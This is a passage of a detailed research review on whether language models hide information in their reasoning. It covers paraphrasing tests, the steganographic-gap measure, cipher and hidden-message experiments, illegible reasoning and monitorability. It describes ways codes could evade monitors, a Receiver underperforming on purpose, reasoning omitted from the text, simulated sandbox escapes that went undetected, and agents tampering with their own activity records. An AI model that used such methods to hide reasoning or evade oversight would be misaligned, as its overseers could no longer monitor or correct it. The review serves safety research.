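These results provide a check on Roger's assumption that paraphrasing removes at least 20% of a code. If 50% accuracy counts as guessing, the mild paraphraser removed none of the reader's advantage over guessing for three of the signals, 8% for the lists, 32% for the choice between "employment" and "job", and all of it for active or passive voice. The assumption therefore holds for two of the six signals with the mild paraphraser. It holds for four with the aggressive one. At the mild paraphraser's 8% removal rate for the lists, a gap of 1.4 points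 would give a limit of 17.5 points, and for the three signals that survived intact there would be no limit.

A reader who has lost the signal should do no worse than chance, so the 38% score for "employment" or "job" suggests that the paraphraser partly reversed the signal. Flipping every decision would give 62% accuracy. This is a weak but real example of a paraphrase replacing one code with another, which a newly trained reader could learn to use.

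Such a reader might therefore recover more than the table suggests. Roger trained a new model on the paraphrases, but Anwar and colleagues only measured how well the original reader performed on paraphrased text, so their experiment tests the paraphraser but not the whole procedure. It also used a different model and a different kind of text, so its removal rates do not directly apply to Claude's paraphrases of mathematics.

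The aggressive paraphraser often did substantial damage. It replaced an income of $11,457 with "more than $11,000" and rounded 12 years up to a decade and a half. In one case it presented annual expenses as monthly ones without changing the number, a twelvefold error.

Anwar and colleagues trained another reader on ordinary summaries and tested it on 2,000 summaries with no planted signal. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered its accuracy from 69% to 66%. On applications that it should have rejected, accuracy fell from 67% to 59%, probably because vaguer wording hid high expenses and other warning signs. The overall drop of 3 points is about twice the gap that Roger observed, even though the summaries contained no code. Applying Roger's bound to this drop would have suggested that encoding might add 15 points.

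The two signals in the meaning raise a different problem. A paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning, so it fails at its job if it removes them. These signals can be hidden even when the text carrying them is easy to understand. A human reading a summary that describes an applicant in unfavourable terms would see only a negative opinion, and would not know that the model had chosen it to indicate nationality.

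Anwar and colleagues caution that signals that develop during reinforcement learning may be noisier than planted ones and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave more room to choose what to emphasize than mathematics does, although a model doing mathematics could still signal something by which method it tries first. On the other hand, real codes might combine several kinds of signal. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail but doesn't measure how often.

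### Why either result can mislead

Anwar and colleagues conclude that either result of the paraphrase-and-retrain test is ambiguous. If the two models score the same, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing. If the model trained on paraphrases does worse, paraphrasing may have removed either a code or ordinary content. Several other explanations are possible, and most can be checked.

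| Result | Alternative explanation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | The paraphraser kept the code | Run the whole test on a model with a planted code |
| No gap | The new model never learned the code, even from the originals | Compare it with the model that wrote them |
| No gap | The code carries something unrelated to the answer | Test what else the text helps a reader to predict |
| Gap | The paraphraser damaged the content | Paraphrase texts known to contain no code |
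| Gap | The new style is harder to learn | Use several paraphrasers with different styles |

The second explanation is that the base model may be unable to learn the code, since it has only about 10,000 examples and the other model may have developed the code over a long period of training. The base model would then gain nothing from the original wording, and paraphrasing would make no difference. But if the model that wrote the originals depended on the code, a base model trained on them without learning it should do clearly worse than the writer. Anthropic reports only a small drop in performance for Opus 4.5, and suggests that part of it could have come from reducing the final responses to bare answers in the training data. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.5 depended heavily on a code that the base model could not learn.

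Even with a perfect paraphraser, the test could not rule out the third explanation. It measures accuracy on the problem the model was solving, so it can detect only hidden codes that help solve that problem. Removing a hidden bit that signals another model to approve a piece of software, for example, would not change mathematics scores.

A model may also have used a code that it no longer needs. It may use the code during reinforcement learning to discover good methods, then describe those methods in ordinary language. Roger pointed out that a new model trained on the paraphrases would learn the methods without the code. A null result would then show that the code was no longer necessary, but not that the original model had never used it.

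Unlike methods that look for suspicious text, the paraphrase test needs no sample of innocent reasoning for comparison, and it could in principle detect a code that is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary writing. Its null results on Claude are reasonable evidence that Claude does not rely heavily on fragile choices of format or wording when it reasons about mathematics. They are much weaker evidence against codes that are repeated throughout a text or carried by its meaning.

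The most useful experiment not yet done is to run the full procedure on a model with a planted code that helps it solve mathematics problems. Researchers could vary how often the code repeats and whether it is in the format, wording or meaning, then see which codes produce a gap after retraining. This would replace the assumed value of r with a measured one for each kind of code. Anwar and colleagues instead recommend the steganographic gap, a measure that avoids paraphrasing by comparing a reader who knows the code with one who does not.

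## Comparing a reader that knows the code with one that does not

The older way of detecting hidden messages is to compare a text with texts that contain none. This does not work for a model's reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues developed the steganographic gap.

### Why classical tests need innocent text

Steganography research traditionally pictures two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The warden has to decide whether a letter looks like the ones innocent prisoners write. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) traces the usual way of making this precise to Cachin in 1998. Let P₀ be the distribution of innocent texts and P₁ the distribution of texts with a hidden message. A scheme is ε-secure if

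KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) ≤ ε,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. If ε is zero, the distributions are identical and no statistical test can separate them. Hopper and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement in 2002, that no efficient algorithm can tell hidden messages from innocent text. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that senders can reduce the difference between the distributions only by hiding less.

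Both definitions require P₀. An investigator who suspects that a camera's photographs contain hidden messages can take innocent ones with the same camera. But a researcher can't collect innocent reasoning from a model without already knowing which of its texts contain no hidden messages. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because ordinary reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

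Even a perfect reference would not expose every hidden message, because some schemes reproduce the distribution of innocent text exactly. Asking a language model whether a text looks suspicious requires no reference, but the model can miss hidden messages that look ordinary and flag strange wording that is a harmless leftover from training.

### Two readers and a task

Anwar and colleagues observe that a hidden message usually serves some purpose. If it helps a reader who can decode it, that reader should do better at some task than a similar reader who cannot.

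The auditor chooses a task with known correct answers Y, some input X that both readers see, and a score. Let Z be the text under examination. For a class of readers V, write U(Y | X) for the best average score without the text and U(Y | X, Z) for the best with it. Generalised usable information is the improvement:

Iᵥ(Z → Y | X) = Uᵥ(Y | X, Z) − Uᵥ(Y | X).

If the score is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer, the improvement is the usable information defined at the start. If the score is accuracy, it is measured in percentage points.

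The Receiver is the reader that may know the code. The Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability that does not. The steganographic gap is the difference between their improvements, and the normalised gap divides it by the Receiver's:

gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

A normalised gap of 0 means that the text helps both readers equally, and 1 means that it helps only the Receiver. In one test, a text raised the Receiver's accuracy by 0.52 and the Sentinel's by 0.37. The gap is 0.15, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29, which means that the Sentinel's gain was 29% smaller than the Receiver's.

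The classical definition is a special case. Suppose half the texts hide a message and the task is to identify them, which the Receiver can always do. The best possible Sentinel then leaves a normalised gap of 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap). A perfectly secure scheme therefore has a normalised gap of 1, and one with ε = 0.02 nats has a gap of at least 0.9. This audit would again require texts known to contain no hidden message. Other tasks avoid this requirement because an auditor can know the answer to a mathematics question without knowing whether the reasoning contains a code.

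### How to measure the gap

When the concern is a model's own reasoning, the model is both the sender and the Receiver. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the audit task. It can be the problem that the model was solving or a different question, such as whether the text reveals a way to cheat on a test.
2. Collect several reasoning texts for each problem.
3. Have the Receiver answer the audit question without the text and then with it. Tell it to answer immediately, so that it cannot work out the solution again.
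4. Do the same with the Sentinel, using the same prompts.
5. If the text lowers a reader's average score, count its improvement as zero, since a reader can always ignore the text.
6. Subtract the Sentinel's improvement from the Receiver's.
7. Repeat with stronger Sentinels and with other audit tasks.

The last step matters because a gap can also arise just because the Sentinel is a worse reader. A gap that persists with very capable Sentinels is better evidence of a code.

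### Encoding a known share of the text

The simplest validation used a code of adjustable strength. Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for grade-school mathematics problems, and the researchers applied a simple cipher to a random share of the words. The Receiver saw the original text, and the Sentinel saw the partly encoded copy with its numbers written out as words. The Sentinel was either the same 14-billion-parameter model or a 3-billion-parameter one.

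| Share of words encoded | Gap with the same model as Sentinel (points) | Gap with the smaller Sentinel (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | −19.1 |
| 20% | 2.7 | −5.5 |
| 30% | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| 70% | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 58.9 |

The gap rose smoothly with the share encoded, as it did on coin-flip puzzles and on harder questions from several academic subjects. This shows that the gap responds to legibility, but not whether it can detect a model's own code, because no model had to write or read one.

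The numbers are negative because the smaller Sentinel started low. Without any text, it solved 15% of the problems and the Receiver solved 32%. With unencoded text, both solved more than 90%, so the Sentinel improved more. When a fifth of the words were encoded, the smaller Sentinel's accuracy fell from 93% to 79%, but the gap was still negative. A weak Sentinel can therefore cause the test to miss a real code as well as produce a false alarm. Testing the same two readers on unencoded text first would show the offset, which here was about 19 points.

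### Models trained to use code words

Anwar and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using models that wrote in code themselves. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B to track whether a coin showed heads or tails through a series of flips. One copy could write its reasoning in ordinary words, another had one code word for heads and one for tails, and the third had two code words for each.

The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Receiver was the copy with four code words and the Sentinel was the plain-language copy. It fell to 0.29, as in the example above, when the Sentinel was instead the copy that knew two of the four words. It was close to zero when the Receiver and Sentinel were the same copy. This last result follows from the definition, because identical readers can differ only by chance, so it checks little more than the amount of noise.

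The number of unknown words did not determine the gap. The plain-language Sentinel also did not know two code words when it read the copy that used only two, but the normalised gap in that case was 0.70.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the gap was high because the plain-language Sentinel was bad at using any reasoning text. The researchers trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the Receiver's answers, and it learned to replace the code words with "heads" and "tails". The Sentinel's improvement rose from 0.04 to 0.48 while the Receiver's stayed at 0.51, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the Receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91. The code words had therefore kept the Sentinel from using the reasoning.

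Making the Sentinel reason for longer about texts with two code words also narrowed the gap, and the Sentinel more often worked out explicitly what the words stood for. Its prompt told it to decode any code words it found, a hint that an ordinary monitor would not have. A report of the gap is therefore incomplete without the Sentinel's instructions and computing budget.

### The same text can hide one thing and reveal another

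To test the choice of audit task, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "I am in evaluation mode" into about half of a set of reasoning texts. They then encoded the words but not the numbers. They used the same texts for two tasks, answering the original question and deciding whether the text mentions being tested.

On the academic questions, with every word encoded, the Receiver's accuracy at answering rose by 26.6 points and the Sentinel's by 24.1, because the numbers contained most of the information the Sentinel needed. An auditor who measured only the answers would have found a gap of 2.5 points, even though the text was almost entirely in cipher. At detecting mentions of testing, the Receiver improved by 37.1 points and the Sentinel did not improve.

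This is a serious limitation for monitoring, where the auditor may not know what a model would hide. Basing audit tasks on specific threats reduces the risk. However, Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden message leaves every gap at zero and still helps the Receiver with a task outside the set. Adding a task can only reduce the range of messages that go undetected.

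### Signals that any model can read

Some encodings can be read without knowing the code. In another version of the loan task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and unfavourable ones for English applicants, without mentioning nationality. When the model made decisions from its own summaries, it reached about 90% accuracy, well above what is possible from the applicants' finances alone.

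The Sentinel was the same model before this training. With the summaries, the Receiver and the Sentinel were both right 88% of the time, so the Sentinel could read the tone just as well. The normalised gap of −1.00 again reflects different starting points. The Receiver gained 11 points from the summaries, so this gap implies that the Sentinel gained 22.

By this measure the summaries were not steganographic. They still let nationality influence a decision it should not have affected, so a gap of zero or less does not mean that a text is harmless. Training had tied the summaries' tone to the applicant's nationality. But when the researchers asked the two models to name that nationality, both did no better than guessing, so an audit based on that question would have missed the link.

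A public code may also become private. The loan task comes from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained their model for longer. Anwar and colleagues report that this model first used tone in the same open way, then switched to a code that the untrained model read less well.

### Six planted signals

The gap detected all six signals that the researchers planted in loan summaries to test paraphrasing. The Receiver had learned the signal and always made the right decision. The Sentinel had learned to decide from 1,500 ordinary summaries and was right 68% of the time on new ones. Without a summary, both could only guess, so the gap is the difference between their accuracies. The last column gives the same measurement after the mild and aggressive paraphrasers rewrote the summaries.

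| Signal | Sentinel's accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Gap after mild / aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 48 | 52 | 51 / 13 |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 66 | 34 | 29 / 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73 | 28 | 12 / −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 74 | 27 | −23 / −21 |
| Neutral summary, or one raising invented risks | 52 | 48 | 47 / 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 72 | 28 | 29 / 30 |

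The financial facts allow about 70% accuracy, so a signal that reveals the answer should produce a gap of about 30 points. Four of the gaps are close to that. The gap for capital letters was too large because those summaries were long and analytical, while the Sentinel had learned from short lists, and it accepted nearly everyone. When the researchers had the Sentinel restate each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which reduces the gap to about 35 points.

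Restating did not help with the invented risks. Anwar and colleagues suggest that this gap really is larger, because the summaries contain misleading claims that only the Receiver can recognise and ignore. But they describe Welsh applicants as always rejected, and the invented risks were in the Welsh summaries. If that is right, the false claims should have pushed the Sentinel towards the correct decision, and an unfamiliar style may explain this gap too.

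All six tests involved a real code, so they show that the gap can detect codes but don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. Unfamiliar formatting alone lowered the Sentinel's score by about 17 points, and the same could happen with harmless text.

The same kind of signal may also count as public with one Sentinel and hidden with another. The favourable and unfavourable readings resemble the open signal in the previous experiment, which an untrained model read easily. But the Sentinel here had learned to decide from ordinary summaries, where the finances mattered, and it gained little from the difference in tone.

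### Checking a paraphraser

A paraphraser that removes a code should also remove the Receiver's advantage. The Sentinel's accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points after paraphrasing, so nearly all the change in the table's last column came from the Receiver's accuracy.

For these Receivers, however, a gap of zero does not mean that paraphrasing has removed the signal. When the code was the choice between active and passive voice, mild paraphrasing removed the signal completely, which left the Receiver guessing and lowered the gap to −23 points. The Receiver had trained on summaries in which the code always gave the answer, so it probably never learned to use the finances. When the code was the choice between numbered and bulleted lists, the Receiver was still right 74% of the time after aggressive paraphrasing, almost halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, even though the gap was only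 8 points.

A negative gap of this kind also shows that the experiment underestimated the Receiver's ability. The definition uses the best reader in the Receiver's class, which should include one that reads the finances as well as the Sentinel. Training the Receiver on both coded and ordinary summaries would make a gap of zero a more meaningful target.

### When the Sentinel does not try

A Sentinel can also fail because it refuses the task. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while inserting a backdoor (a fault triggered by one secret input) into a program. The audit task was to recover that input from the reasoning. They repeated the test with increasing amounts of fine-tuning, using ordinary GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as Sentinels. Normalised gaps are in brackets.

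| Fine-tuning examples | Receiver's improvement (points) | Gap with GPT-4.1 as Sentinel | Gap with GPT-5 as Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 | −4.6 (−0.11) | 15.2 (0.32) |
| 3,000 | 81.4 | 7.9 (0.10) | 39.3 (0.48) |
| 4,000 | 88.5 | 7.0 (0.08) | 43.9 (0.50) |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 9.0 (0.10) | 56.3 (0.65) |
| 6,000 | 23.5 | 4.7 (0.20) | 23.5 (1.00) |

GPT-5 is the more capable model, but its gaps were much larger. The researchers found that it often returned an empty answer when given the cipher, even when the prompt presented the task as decoding. They suspect that its safety training caused this. GPT-4.1 could read most of the cipher, so the large gaps with GPT-5 mainly reflect refusals. Replacing a Sentinel with a newer model is not enough to rule out a mismatch, because an auditor also has to check that the new model attempts the task.

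The table also casts doubt on the claim that the gap grows steadily with training. The normalised gap with GPT-5 reached its maximum at 6,000 examples, but the gap in points fell by more than half because the Receiver could recover far fewer secrets. Dividing by a small improvement can make a weak result look perfect, and reporting both readers' improvements alongside the ratio would avoid this. The sample at that training size was probably also small, since every reported success rate matches a whole number of successes out of 85, which would fit 17 cases scored five times.

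False positives can occur even when the Sentinel answers every question. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the text is just a noisy measurement of the right answer. A Receiver that can set a sensible threshold is right 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that cannot, and always gives the same answer, is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points although nobody has hidden anything.

### Codes that the gap can miss

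A hidden message may become useful only when the Receiver learns something else. Suppose the audit tests whether the Receiver can recover a bit Y, and W is a random bit that is available in real use but not during the audit. The sender encrypts Y XOR W so that only the Receiver can decrypt it. During the audit, the Receiver decrypts the message but learns nothing about Y, so the gap is zero. Once it also knows W, it can recover Y completely. An audit therefore needs to reproduce the conditions of real use, including information that a model could find with its tools. A model's awareness that it is being tested could also act as W.

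Delay causes a similar problem, because a message that tells another model to act next month has no effect on a task that ends today. The measure also misses hidden information that doesn't help with any task in the audit, such as a watermark identifying the company that produced a text. That is reasonable for detecting dangerous messages, but a small gap therefore can't establish that a text contains no hidden information.

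A Receiver might also deliberately underperform to conceal that it knows the code. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the Receiver would have to match a Sentinel whose ability it may not know. Ignoring a text completely would be conspicuous, but a Receiver could use the plain meaning and ignore only the hidden part. It would then score about as well as a Sentinel of similar ability, without needing to know which Sentinel the auditor had chosen. The experiments did not include a Receiver that tried to evade the audit, so it is unknown how well the method would detect one.

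### Independent evidence

All the evidence for the gap comes from the paper that introduced it, which tested only codes that its researchers had planted or trained into models. No independent group appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), the nearest independent work, describes a slightly different test, in which models solved one problem inside text that appeared to be about another. To check whether a model used the hidden steps, Schulz et al. compared its accuracy with those steps to its accuracy when it had to answer without writing anything. They also changed one hidden value to see whether the error carried through to the answer. In the task that made hiding easiest, GPT-5.5 was right 92% of the time with the hidden steps and 46% without them, where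 guessing would give 50%.

That comparison shows that the writer benefits from its own text, which is the Receiver's half of the gap. Schulz and colleagues also had a monitor, GPT-5-mini, rate how suspicious the text looked, but they did not measure the other half, which is how much the text would help a reader without the code. Giving the same texts to a Sentinel would test the gap on hidden reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer.

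## Unreadable reasoning and encoding on request

Some models write reasoning that looks strange, and some can encode information when a researcher tells them to. Arguments that models hide things in their reasoning often rest on these two observations, but strange text may carry no information, and a model that can encode on request may never do so otherwise. This section therefore separates results about ability (what a model can do when told or trained to), tendency (what it does without being told) and actual use (what happens in real work).

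### Strange words and illegible passages

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) read the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 while testing it for covert misbehavior. o3 kept using ordinary English words, such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers", where their usual meanings didn't fit. Either a private vocabulary or a verbal tic could explain the repetition. The odd usage isn't concealed, since anyone who reads the text can see it. It is at most encoded reasoning, and only if the words help o3 reach its answers.

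Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested whether unreadable reasoning helps models answer questions. Many of the 14 reasoning models in the study, with the exception of Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave readable answers. When Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts mattered. But across many attempts at the same question, the more legible attempts were neither more nor less likely to be right.

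These results come from different kinds of test, which may be why they seem to conflict. The first test deleted the illegible passages but had no matched control. Deleting them also removes any ordinary intermediate results they contain, so a fairer comparison would delete the same amount of readable text from similar places.

The second test measures a correlation, which can miss a real benefit of illegible text if models write it mainly when they are struggling. In this invented example, half the attempts at a question go well from the start and half go badly. Illegible text adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success in both halves, but it is three times as common in the half that goes badly.

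| | Success with legible text | Success with illegible text |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt going well | 70% | 90% |
| Attempt going badly | 30% | 50% |
| All attempts | 60% | 60% |

The overall rates are equal because three quarters of the illegible attempts were going badly, compared with one quarter of the legible ones. Jose also found that legibility fell on harder questions, so this kind of masking is plausible.

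The strange text may instead be a leftover habit from training. Reinforcement learning on final answers makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, including tokens that didn't contribute to the success, so a phrase that happened to appear in several early successes could keep appearing. This would explain why illegible text doesn't predict success. It could also explain why performance drops when the text is deleted, because a model that has always reasoned with these phrases may perform worse without them even if they mean nothing.

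The two explanations predict different outcomes when a new model is trained on a cleaned-up version of the reasoning. If the phrases are only a habit, the new model should do just as well. The paraphrase-and-retrain results showed no important loss for Claude in mathematics, but they don't cover o3 or the models whose reasoning Jose found illegible. The steganographic gap would show only whether o3 gets more from its odd words than a similar model does.

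Software is another possible cause of strange text. Schulz and colleagues note that hosts may serve the same model at different numerical precisions, which can change its accuracy. Precision could plausibly affect legibility too, so studies of such text should report which host they used.

The denser reasoning that Anthropic reported in Claude Mythos 5 is a milder case. It may be shorthand that a capable reader could expand, like an expert's notes. Anthropic also reported that every deceptive action it found in Mythos 5 left some sign in the reasoning. This offers limited reassurance, because a deceptive action that left no sign would have been harder to find.

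### Telling models to encode

In studies of encoding on request, researchers tell the model to encode information, so the results measure its ability to do so. These studies need two controls. The first tests whether the model can guess the answer or work it out without the encoded text, which would make a correct answer weak evidence of encoding. The second tests whether a monitor can see the message, since it isn't hidden if the monitor can.

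*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pass short hidden messages and reason in encoded form. Under standard conditions, the models could not pass a message without a monitor noticing. They could with extra help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on a scheme. Their best result for hidden reasoning was much more modest. According to Schulz and colleagues, the models tracked a variable with two possible values through a few updates.

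Such a task is a weak test because guessing is right half the time and many models can track the variable without writing. Schulz and colleagues found that newer models nearly solve the short version without writing anything, which leaves little room for encoded text to help. They also tried to reproduce the small improvement that Zolkowski and colleagues reported, and concluded that it probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

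Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, dropped the requirement that the text look innocent. They prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in one of 28 ciphers. Accuracy on the problems often fell sharply, even with ciphers the models could translate accurately into English. The models did well with widely known ciphers, and they reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in the text models learn from. This is somewhat reassuring for monitoring, since a monitor trained on similar text will probably know the same ciphers.

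*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models on hiding information in text. In the main task, the models answered an everyday question while hiding a sequence of numbers in the answer. Karpov turned off their separate reasoning where possible, so they could not prepare the message out of sight. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on short sequences.

| Digits to hide | Numbers correct (%) | Whole sequence correct (%) |
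|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92 | 54 |
| 8 | 78 | 54 |
| 16 | 29 | 0 |
| 26 | 19 | 0 |

Chance can't explain the short sequences. Karpov estimated that ordinary prose would match any one digit about 6% of the time, so it would match four in a row about once in 77,000 attempts. Karpov had another copy of the same model act as a monitor to check whether the message was in plain view. The accuracy and monitor scores are separate, so the 92% doesn't measure how often the model successfully concealed the message.

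The task also probably does not involve reasoning. The prompt specifies the sequence's start, end and step size, so a model can work out each number from the prompt without using anything it has hidden so far. Karpov treats counting as a minimum requirement, arguing that a model that can't count in hidden text can't reason in it either. But passing the counting test does not show that a model can reason in hidden text.

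For the harder ability, Karpov asked five models to solve arithmetic and school mathematics problems in hidden text. None succeeded in 83 trials. GPT-5.2 gave two correct answers, but its encoding failed both times, so it had apparently solved the problems without using the text. Karpov had included baselines for this possibility, in which models answered directly or after 200 meaningless tokens. The sample is small, about 17 trials per model if they were evenly divided. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 17 trials about 17% of the time.

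Refusals make the models' scores harder to compare. GPT-4.1 scored higher at counting than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than inability. In six of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused the instruction and then partly followed it, so a stated refusal does not rule out compliance.

### Hiding a message and reasoning through it

Schulz and colleagues asked why hidden messages had proved so much easier than hidden reasoning. They compared three behaviors:

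- **Hidden messages:** the model hides values that the prompt supplies.
- **Encoded reasoning:** the model works through a problem in text that is openly unreadable.
- **Hidden reasoning:** the model works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another.

Researchers tried instructions with examples, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations. With instructions alone, several models could hide messages accurately without arousing a monitor's suspicion. On hidden reasoning tasks, the models typically got the first few values right and guessed the rest. They seem to have computed those first values internally and written them down, without reading them back to compute the next ones.

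Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to track a two-valued variable through five steps. It mastered encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages within about 100 training steps, but its hidden reasoning had reached only 69% accuracy after 760 training steps. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%, so this score may not reflect any hidden reasoning.

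Fine-tuning shows what models can learn when they don't have to discover the method themselves. In the main experiment, the models had to keep a running sum with three possible values.

| Model | Steps to learn hidden messages | Steps to learn hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not learned in 10,000 |
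| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not learned in 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not learned in 2,000 |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because, for each value, the model has to decode the last one, compute the next and encode it while also writing sensible text about something else. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

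The hypothesis fits the one setting where models learned hidden reasoning easily. The visible task was a packing puzzle whose answers contain many arbitrary choices, so the model could encode values without disturbing the visible answer. GPT-5.5, the only one of nine models to succeed from instructions alone, kept its encoding accurate for all 24 steps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. When Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value in the successful runs, no model recovered the true sequence beyond the first three or four positions, which suggests the models relied on what they had written.

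In a variation that comes closer to testing tendency, Schulz and colleagues rewarded models only for the final answer to the hidden problem, not for the steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B still learned to encode the steps and reached 100% accuracy within 30 training steps, while the smaller Qwen model stayed at chance. This shows that a reward for correct answers can be enough to make a model use an encoding it already has. It doesn't show that a model would invent one, because the prompt supplied both the hidden problem and the encoding.

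Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors look closely at arbitrary choices in agents' ordinary work, such as the names of variables in a program. They report that nobody has observed hidden reasoning in a production model, possibly because training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, because models have too little control over what they write in it, or because the skill is hard to learn. Their experiments address the last reason. The strongest models received only instructions, while smaller ones received the heavier training, so the results could underestimate what a leading company's model could learn.

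### Inferring the ability from transfer

A model that fails to encode on request may be refusing or deliberately underperforming. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, December 2026) proposed looking for the ability indirectly through transfer learning, in which training on one task changes how well or how quickly a model learns another. If a model already has a skill, it should need less training on a task that depends on that skill.

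It is hard to identify which skill transferred, because a model might learn a hidden-reasoning task quickly if it is already good at hiding messages, at reasoning in code or at the underlying problem. Schulz and colleagues found that several models that easily learned the first two skills never learned to combine them, which makes this a serious concern. A convincing test would have to show faster learning than those component skills can explain. Even then, it would show only that a model can hide its reasoning, not whether it does so in ordinary work.

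### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can keep its reasoning from a monitor without using a code, either by solving the problem without writing or by leaving out the revealing part. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined both possibilities in December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

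The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. These times measure difficulty for people, so they don't show how many dependent steps the model completed internally or whether the gain came from recurrent depth, the technique Astra reportedly uses.

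This makes the no-writing baseline more important in tests of hidden reasoning. A new model may be able to solve a problem without writing that an older model could solve only by writing, in which case a correct answer would not show whether the text carried any of the reasoning. Researchers need to measure the baseline again for each new model and choose problems that the model still can't solve without writing.

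AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over this text. AISI found that recent models follow such instructions better than earlier ones, though they still struggle when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. This improvement weakens the second of the three explanations for why nobody has seen hidden reasoning in production. However, omission differs from encoding because no reader can recover content that is missing from the text, so the steganographic gap would not detect it.

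AISI also simulated escapes from a restricted computing environment. With the weakest safeguards, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning, so this result isn't evidence of hidden reasoning. Ifeng notes that AISI tested a pre-release version with the model's safeguards turned off, and that the 45% excludes the 64% of trials in which the model refused. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all trials.

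OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. This suggests a response to oversight, but shorter reasoning is not necessarily coded, and the agents had been told about the monitor. AISI gave no figures for how often models omit content outside its tests. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken internal monitoring. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

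### What newer models have overtaken

The 2025 finding that hidden reasoning stops after a few simple updates no longer holds for newer models, since GPT-5.5 managed 24 updates on the packing puzzle. The finding still holds for more general text. No model that Schulz and colleagues tested with instructions alone benefited from hidden reasoning when the visible answer could be about anything.

The 2025 finding that models could get hidden messages past a monitor only with extra help, such as a private scratchpad, also needs updating. Newer models can do so without private reasoning once they have a scheme, and GPT-5.5 needed only a description of the task, with no examples. The monitors differed between the studies, so part of the change may come from a monitor that was less likely to flag messages.

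The argument that a model must write down difficult reasoning is still sound, but it now applies to fewer problems. A 2025 safety case that assumed a model could not solve a 20-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning would not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

The results of Guo and colleagues have held up better. Recent models quickly learn to track a few values in an unfamiliar code, but solving mathematics problems in one is far harder. Repeating the original tests on the 2026 models would show whether they can now do that too.

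## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

Training on a text can change a model in ways that may only appear later, in its answers about a different subject. Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A student model trained on sequences from a teacher model came to favour the same animal as the teacher, although the sequences contained only numbers. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

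### The experiment

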